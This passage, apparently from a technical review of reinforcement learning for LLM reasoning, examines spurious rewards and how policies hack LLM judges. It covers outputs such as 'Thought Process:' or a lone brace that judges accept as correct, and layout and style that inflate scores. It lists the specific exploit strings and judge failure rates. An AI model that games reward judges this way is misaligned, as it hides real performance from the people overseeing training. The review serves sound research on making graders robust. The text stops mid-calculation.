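For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format reward produced about 85% of the total improvement within 15 steps and then stopped helping. With a length score added, the model's average was higher than with the reward for correct answers. More than half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved ten of the 30 problems instead of eight. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rewarding format and length can nearly match rewarding correct answers than that it can do better. On the Llama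 and Mathstral models, rewarding correct answers remained clearly better than rewarding format alone.

A second test by Xin and colleagues shows that the format-only gain came mostly from more responses having a valid format. On MATH-500, with responses sampled at a moderate level of randomness, the format reward raised the share in a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Since Xin and colleagues treat a valid format as necessary for a correct answer, dividing accuracy by the share in a valid format gives the accuracy of the well-formatted responses. The format reward barely improved this figure, from 71% to 73%, while a reward for correct answers raised it to 78%.

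The untrained model scored 50.8% on MATH-500 when it always chose its most likely next token, 11 points lower than with random sampling. A change in sampling method alone can therefore look like a sizable gain from training.

### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random. When a fair coin decides the reward, right and wrong responses get the same reward on average (J is 0), so training should not tend to favor correct answers. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers.

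A random reward did better than a direct reward for using the box, so learning to use the box probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The effect also depended heavily on the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports weaker improvements from such rewards for OLMo2 and Llama 3, and random rewards reliably made the base Llama models worse.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update, could produce gains even when rewards are random. With a typical setting, a token's probability can rise by at most a fifth of its current value before the limit applies, so a token at 0.80 can reach 0.96, but one at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. The limit might therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write, and in Qwen2.5-Math those habits might be good ones.

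Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but this sometimes came with higher accuracy and sometimes with lower. These results are strong evidence against clipping as the main cause of the gains.

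A measured gain may come from contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained models on random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a popular wrong answer, and argued that the gains on MATH-500 came mostly from memorized problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a test question and checked whether they could fill in the rest of the question and its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of having memorized MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not, which fits the pattern of which models improved.

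Yan and colleagues also located layers in the Qwen model that seemed to trigger the recall of stored answers. They built a detector for prompts likely to cause such recall and suppressed the relevant neurons only when it fired. The detector fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved after training, and suppression turned 19 of the right answers wrong. It fired on none of the 100 problems from LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark believed to be free of leaks.

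So at least some of the new successes depended on recall. But the model still answered 109 of the 128 questions correctly after the intervention, either because the stored answers were spread more widely through it or because it had reached them some other way. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think better formatting and more consistent solution structure may explain this smaller gain.

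Xin and colleagues reported larger gains on newer problems with their own rewards. On AIME 2025, which was published after the Qwen2.5 models, their 7-billion-parameter model went from solving one of 30 problems to solving five with the format reward and seven with the format and length rewards together. On LiveMathBench, its score rose from 5% to 11% with the format reward and 10% with both. These tests are small, but the model could not have memorized their problems in pretraining.

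Chen and colleagues proposed that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. In a group of G rollouts with n correct, assigning rewards by coin flip reduces the total push toward correct responses by an average of n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, that loss is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. It is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula alone does not show that models that are usually right are harmed less. Chen and colleagues therefore add that when most responses are correct, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong ones.

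Their experiments partly support this. A distilled Llama model, trained on outputs from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. That run had no clipping and later collapsed, but runs with clipping also improved. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear progress when they trained it on harder competition problems.

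Chen and colleagues describe both the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, which weakens the Llama result as evidence against contamination. Their account is also more convincing on why random rewards might do little damage than on why they should help.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers can't explain the gains they found. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released copies from many points in pretraining. Random rewards did little for a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage. For a checkpoint from shortly after that stage, when the model was training on a mixture with more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

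Both checkpoints then received the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses was identical, so the explanation from model strength is incomplete, and something about the state of the model also affects what it learns from them.

Mao and colleagues also replaced each question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The instruction contained both a cue to reason and an answer format, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce answers it could already reach more reliably.

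The results behind these averages depend heavily on luck. Four of the eight runs in the 26.8-point result ended with accuracy between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of twelve checkpoints from that stage of training. At one checkpoint, random rewards lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points. A large gain in a single run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence about a model or a method.

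Clipping now looks like the weakest of the three explanations. Contamination probably accounts for part of the original result on MATH-500, and the later experiments show that random updates can also bring out skills that some models have but rarely use.

### The first two words

Better formatting can also change the solution itself. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest, without changing its parameters or giving it examples.

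Starting Olmo-3-7B's response with two tokens, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained counterpart. The researchers found these openings without an answer key. They listed the openings each model was already likely to write, sampled several solutions from each, and kept the one whose solutions agreed with each other most often.

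The scorer gave no credit for "Okay", but the word led the model to work through the problem at greater length and check its steps, and the model then reached more correct answers. Length alone didn't explain the improvement. Some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below the untouched model, and "Okay" kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length, for limits of about a thousand tokens or more.

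Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same useful openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models' next-token predictions differed most in the first two positions and were mostly the same after that. When training started with the opening already fixed, further updates added little.

The effect of opening with "Okay" comes from the training data. In one stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with the word. Wang and colleagues repeated a short version of that stage with every "okay" changed to "chicken". When responses opened with "Chicken", the resulting model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

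None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B, and "Alright," did not improve Qwen's programming. Both trained models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the experiments are weaker evidence about commercial models that go through several stages of post-training.

### What such a gain is worth

A gain in strict accuracy alone helps users whose software reads the answer from a fixed place, but a person reading the same response would hardly notice the difference. The gain from "Okay" helps both because the model gets more problems right. Most users see one response, so they benefit if the model produces its best responses more often, even if it could already produce them.

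Repeated sampling suggests that much of the improvement is of this kind. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Xin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 within 64 attempts before training and 94.4% after training on correct answers. On the harder AIME 2024, the same training raised that figure from 63.3% to 73.3%, a gain of three problems.

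Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and stopped after a few hundred steps, the period when format changes have the greatest influence. In the training run that Du and colleagues tracked most closely, 86% of the total strengthening of internal features occurred within 50 steps. Progress then seemed to level off because they had scheduled the learning rate to shrink.

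After a restart at a constant learning rate and another 2,000 steps of training, the model used the required format 98.3% of the time. Lenient accuracy rose from the base model's 0.300 to 0.408, and strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408. About 30% of the strict gain therefore came from more correct answers, a larger share than in the short run on GSM8K.

Harder problems may also leave more room for better reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, and accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. Two measures of the quality of the written reasoning also rose, from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper also found that these measures can fall on other tasks while accuracy improves.

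## LLM judges that accept an opening phrase or a symbol as a correct answer

The word "Okay" helped Olmo because a longer, more careful solution followed it. When an LLM judge gives the reward, a model can get it for an opening phrase alone. Some judges that can match "28 pencils" with an answer key of "28" also accept "Thought process:" as a match.

### A policy that stopped after the first line

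Zhao and colleagues came across this problem in a training run that had gone wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset built from web pages. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, set the reward by comparing each response with the reference answer. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, with normalized rewards and a small KL penalty.

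During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from the reference copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and a further 2% with one of eleven similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

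Training with that judge gave the policy little incentive to solve the problems. Real attempts would have matched the opener's reward only if the judge had accepted nine in ten of them, which is a lot to expect from a 7-billion-parameter model on mixed questions. The shortcut was probably easy to find, because many ordinary solutions begin with a line of this kind and the policy only had to stop after writing it. To anyone watching only the reward, the model would have seemed to get nearly everything right.

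This was a single run, but others have seen the same thing. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study by Li and colleagues in which a policy trained on MATH problems against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

### Ten strings and five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by submitting ten fixed strings as answers to every question in five test sets. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH, four decades of AIME problems and two collections covering many subjects. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

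The prompt for general-purpose judges already covered this case, with instructions to compare only the final answer with the reference and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table gives false-positive rates, in percent, for eight of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Colon, on MATH | "Thought process:", on MATH | Average over all strings and test sets | Highest single rate |
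|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 91.7 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.6 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 8.3 | 55.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are small models that their developers fine-tuned to grade answers. Such training usually helps, but the averages can hide serious weaknesses. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" as a correct answer on 0.1% of the AIME problems and "Thought process:" on 87.0%, so a developer who tested only the first string would have thought the judge was safe.

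How often a judge accepts empty responses also depends on the subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an average of 0.7% of them on one of the mixed-subject sets and 28.2% on AIME. GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted a smaller share on AIME (3.6%) than on the grade-school math problems (21.5%).

Tests on ordinary responses reveal almost nothing about this weakness. The Qwen2.5-72B judge agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama-3-70B graded 92.5% of the responses correctly on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer, yet it was the worst of all the judges on empty responses. Benchmarks like this contain real attempts at an answer, so a judge can do well by telling right attempts from wrong ones, without ever grading a response that makes no attempt.

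Strings other than these ten also produce false positives. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the English openers and tried a few on GPT-4o. The model wrongly accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer on 50.0% of GSM8K problems, and "mental process" on 16.1%.

### Larger judges, longer reasoning and more votes

None of the usual fixes for a weak judge reliably helped, whether using a bigger model, letting it reason before it decides, or taking a vote over several verdicts.

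Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate rose and fell as model size increased. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but it agreed too little with human graders to be useful as a judge (kappa 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter judge was therefore much safer than the 72-billion-parameter judge used in the run that collapsed.

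Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step and give five verdicts, then took the majority verdict. The next table shows average false-positive rates over the ten strings, in percent, first for a one-word verdict and then for reasoning with a majority vote.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
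| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B went from judging grade-school problems fairly cautiously to accepting almost nine in ten empty answers. But on one of the mixed-subject sets, the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% with reasoning. The test added reasoning and voting together, so it can't show which caused either change. Voting could not have done much here, though, because it removes errors that vary between samples, and a judge that accepts a colon nine times out of ten will also accept it by majority.

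A panel of different models isn't necessarily much better than a single judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so heavily that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### A more accurate judge that gave a worse reward

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the precision of a rule-based checker with the flexibility of an LLM judge.

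They found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, so this problem will probably grow as policies improve. On the hardest of four mathematics datasets, one popular checker recognized only 78% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid grader, in which an LLM judge checks only the responses that the rule rejected. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a Qwen2.5-7B policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rule alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

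They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct grading, and it improved on the usual measures. On responses that the rule had rejected, the share of correct answers the judge recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

The judge was worse as a reward. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions and used its verdicts as the oracle reward. The training reward stayed close to the oracle reward for about 450 steps and then rose sharply. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to output either a lone symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters, both of which the judge accepted as correct. Even the best checkpoint from the run averaged only 55.6, which erased nearly all the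 benefit of the hybrid grader.

The same thing happened on other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 with the rule alone. On general science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the final policy scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 41.4 with the rule alone and 36.4 before training.

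GPT-4o is an odd choice of oracle because it often accepted empty responses in the ten-string audit. Huang and colleagues found that it agreed closely with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93), but they tested it on ordinary responses, where other fallible judges also score well. This flaw doesn't undermine the finding, because if GPT-4o accepted some of the braces and gibberish, the policy's true reward was even lower than measured.

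### Judges that reason and judges that only classify

Huang and colleagues then tested a wider range of judges without any training, using 13 kinds of empty or deceptive response to 471 problems. Some responses were symbols or random text. Others addressed the grader, asserting that the answer was correct or imitating instructions, and these could work even better. One judge accepted 77.9% of the responses that asserted they were correct and referred vaguely to a justification.

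The fine-tuned judge was more vulnerable on average than the model it came from, but only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning alone. These are the acceptance rates for some of the judges, in percent.

| Judge | Symbols | Random text | Average of 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 23.7 |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
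| The same judge before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two xVerify models are discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict directly, whereas generative verifiers first write out some reasoning. To test whether they would also hold up in training, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B in the hybrid grader. The training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% at step 550, slightly above the 20.4% from the best run with the untrained judge. This is good evidence, but it comes from one run, which ended only about a hundred steps after the point where the fine-tuned generative judge had failed.

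Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. A generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading response can introduce errors into that text. Training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features of a response. They didn't test the two reasons separately.

The ten-string audit shows that skipping the reasoning is not enough on its own to protect a judge. Most of the judges there had to output YES or NO with no reasoning, and Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted most of the empty strings. The safest judges in both studies had also been trained on many labeled examples of grading. Multi-sub RM learned from 160,000 examples labeled by Qwen2.5-72B and was far harder to fool than Qwen2.5-72B itself. Fine-tuned judges that reason first, such as General-Verifier, still had serious weaknesses. The combination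 of a direct verdict and specific training seems to be what matters, although these judges also differ in their training data. Zhao and colleagues later reduced the average false positive rate for a judge of this type to 0.1% by adding truncated answers to its training.

The untrained judge in the successful hybrid run also accepted almost a quarter of the symbols, but the policy in that run never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the exploit. Lyu and colleagues have since shown that exploitation depends on both how often the policy writes a string and how often the judge accepts it.

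### Why a judge that has the answer still says yes

The judge in these studies only has to compare a response with the reference answer, which requires no mathematics. If the reference answer is 28 and the response is "Thought process:", a judge that accepts the response cannot be comparing the two properly.

One experiment gives a strong clue about what the judge does instead. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, one of the mixed-subject sets, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The effect of removing the question also helps explain why the same model looks so bad in the first table and so good in the last one. Huang and colleagues left the question out when they tested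 untrained judges, and their prompt also told the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference answer. If both answers are 28, for example, the judge outputs "yes". The researchers observed Claude 4 occasionally doing this and hypothesize that the other large models do the same.

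If they are right, false positives should be most common on problems that the judge can solve. The results for reasoning and voting fit this prediction well. All four judges accepted empty answers most often on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME. Llama-3-8B's rate dropped from 77.9% on GSM8K to 7.9% on AIME. Reasoning lets a judge solve the problem, which would also explain why it made Qwen2.5-7B so much worse on GSM8K and almost no worse on AIME.

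The one-word verdicts fit the hypothesis less well. Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more empty answers as the problems got harder, and the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that prompted the hypothesis, rose from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME. Solving the problem plausibly explains the errors of judges that reason, and perhaps those of Qwen2.5-72B, but the other judges' errors must have another cause.

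Evidence from ordinary answers suggests that judges don't always rely on the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and tested whether judges graded against the replacements. The judges often failed to do so when a replacement contradicted the answer they would have given themselves. When the two agreed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Judges can evidently grade against a reference, but some favor their own answer over it. The experiment doesn't show that they do the same with a blank response.

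A judge may also fill in what a response leaves out. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic puzzle in which a model drew a conclusion without citing the rule it depended on. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

Something similar seems to have happened with the brace. Huang and colleagues print their fine-tuned judge's reasoning on a sum whose answer is 0.3, where the policy had responded only with "{". The judge described this response as a set containing only 0.3, reasoned that the set is equivalent to the number, and accepted it. The judge could have taken the 0.3 from the reference answer or solved the sum itself, but the number wasn't in the policy's response. With the gibberish, the judge did little more than repeat the characters before declaring the two answers equivalent. Neither transcript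 proves what caused the verdict, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### Newer judges

The models in these two studies are now old. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues published an audit that includes two open models from that year, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used 14 strings, the same 471 problems and Huang and colleagues' prompt without the question.

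Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and a one-word verdict on 0.4%, and it rejected the other twelve strings every time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a lone "{" on 84.7%.

Under the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems and "{" on 69%. The newer models have almost stopped accepting opening phrases, the weakness that started this line of research, but one of them accepts the brace more often than its predecessor did. That judge never saw the question, so it can't be accepting the brace as a result of solving the problem. It may be treating the brace as the start of the reference answer, as Huang and colleagues' judge appeared to do, but the audit measured only how often it accepted the brace.

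How often Qwen2.5-7B accepts an opening phrase also depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt, and leaving out the question does not reliably prevent the error. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, this judge accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and on no GSM8K or AIME problems. Lyu and colleagues also left it out, but used a different set of mathematics problems and a prompt that asked for a boxed 0 or 1 instead of YES or NO, and found a rate of 86%.

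A judge that rejects one symbol may still accept another. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8.3% of Huang and colleagues' assorted symbols, but 69% when the symbol was always "{". Lyu and colleagues tried only one string of each kind, so Qwen3.8-27B could still accept a symbol they didn't try. Accuracy on real responses is a poor guide to this weakness. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.7% on a balanced set of real responses from the policy, while xVerify-0.5B scored 98.5% on the same kind of test and accepted none of the 14 strings on more than 0.4% of the problems.

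Lyu and colleagues audited only open models. The closed-model rates in the ten-string audit come from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers who use a current closed model as a judge would have to measure its rate again with their own prompt.

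## Layout and style that graders mistake for quality

A grader that rejects every empty string may still accept a wrong answer with headings and bolded key terms. Such an answer looks much more like a good response than a lone "{", which any reader can see isn't an answer.

Researchers first documented this weakness in preference models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer and supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of the early work focused on length, because preference models gave longer responses higher scores and policies learned to pad. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to six other features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone.

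### Lists, bold text and emojis

They first counted these features in existing collections of comparisons. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' responses, 7.6% of the winning responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the losing ones. In about 170,000 comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 chose the winners, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. In both collections, the winning responses were also longer and more likely to contain lists.

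These counts don't prove bias, because better models may use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues therefore took responses with one of the features, removed it, and had each preference model compare the two versions. Since the versions differed only in that feature, an unbiased model should choose the formatted one about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of six models chose the formatted version, out of 200 pairs for each feature.

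| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 58 |

Every model except Zephyr preferred bold text, most of them by a wide margin. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues think this separate scoring may explain why format preferences are weaker in UltraFeedback than in datasets of overall judgments.

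A preference model can pick up such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold text or lists from a training set, then added about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, in which the version with a list was marked better. The resulting model chose lists 71.5% of the time, up from 51%. With about 500 pairs favoring bold text, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%.

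They then trained policies against a reward model that had both biases, including two with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses to 60,000 prompts before training began. The online version trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and the latest policy wrote new responses for each round. After one round, the online policy used bold text and lists about as often as the offline policy did after all 60,000 prompts, and that use kept growing. PPO, the online algorithm on which GRPO is based, also produced more of this formatting than offline DPO.

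Online training amplifies the bias because a policy that has learned to write more lists produces more of them, and the reward model again scores them highly. GRPO can amplify a bias in the same way, because it grades fresh rollouts at every step. In offline training, the responses contain only as much formatting as the starting model used. Adding a list is also much easier than improving an answer.

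### The run that jumped at step 400

It is debatable whether any of this is an error in preference training, since many people like lists and bold text and a model of their preferences should reflect that. A judge that compares an answer with a reference has a narrower job, but *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which layout affected that judgment too.

Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions while keeping their ability to do mathematics and answer factual questions. The experiment paired each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures, for 16 GRPO runs. GPT-4o graded responses to HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, by comparing each response with the reference answer. It also graded the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su used only for testing.

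Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone, and little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, its judged accuracy rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. Training on one set of questions could hardly have taught a small model the answers to another, so Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answers. The table gives the results, in percent, for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

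| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, one of the mixed rewards | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The judge accepted 47 of the suspect model's 150 responses, but only 10 of the 150 contained the reference answer, two fewer than before training. By Su's count, 85% of the accepted responses did not contain it. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of responses, and 16.0% contained the reference. Su doesn't explain why the judged score on the fixed sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

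Searching for the reference answer is a crude check, because a response can mention the right name and still be wrong, or give the right answer in other words. But for the other three models in the table, the search counted at least as many responses as correct as the judge did, so it is unlikely to have missed dozens of correct answers in just one run.

The model's style had changed. It used headings in 59% of its HotpotQA responses, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and included an invented "Key context" section in 55%, compared with at most 13% elsewhere. Its responses were also longer, with more bold text and bullet points. Su ran the judge on the responses five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 95% to 97% of the items, so the error was systematic.

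### Changing the layout and keeping the answer

To test whether layout alone could change the verdict, Su had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and other structure to several models' responses without changing their answers. The same judge then graded the new versions. Su repeated the test using a different OpenAI model to rewrite the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses judged correct.

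| Test set and model | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before this training | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| SimpleQA, mixed rewards | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA, before this training | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA, mixed rewards | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA only | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

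Rewriting more than tripled the untrained model's score on SimpleQA. It lowered the suspect model's score in three of four comparisons, which makes sense if that model's responses already had a layout the judge favored. In the fourth, the suspect model gained 10 points, which fits that explanation less well.

GPT-4o's task here was to check correctness. If the reference answer is 1912 and the response says 1915, the response is still wrong when the date is under a heading. Clear layout helps readers, and someone choosing between two responses may reasonably prefer the tidier one. But the test holds the answer fixed and measures only whether the correctness score changes, so the usefulness of good layout can't justify the increase.

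The test depends on the rewriting model not changing the answers. A model that knew the right answer might have corrected a wrong one, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer.

Layout was probably only part of the shortcut. The suspect model scored 26 points above the untrained one on SimpleQA, while rewriting raised the untrained model's score by only 12 to 15 points. The invented "Key context" sections may account for some of the rest, because they look to the judge like supporting evidence.

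Su then replaced the judge. The original prompt was long, with worked examples and detailed rules for cases such as typos and hedged answers. With the new five-line prompt, the judge sees the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and must say in one word whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su also removed the randomness from the judge's sampling. Many more training runs followed, with various models and datasets, and none showed the problem.

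That is encouraging, but the old judge had also caused no visible trouble in 15 runs out of 16. If the chance of a shortcut emerging had stayed at 1 in 16, 20 further runs would all have looked clean about 27% of the time. Bringing that probability below 5% would take 47 clean runs. Running the rewriting test on the new judge would be a more direct check, but Su doesn't report doing so.

### Style under a process reward model

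In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can inflate scores from a process reward model (PRM), which evaluates the working as well as the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only rewards from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. This PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and they used its estimate at the last step as the score for the whole solution. During training the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%.

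They then had the trained policy attempt problems from the 2025 AIME and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had produced the higher scores, rephrasing should have made little difference. The starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472.

Gain from training: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395
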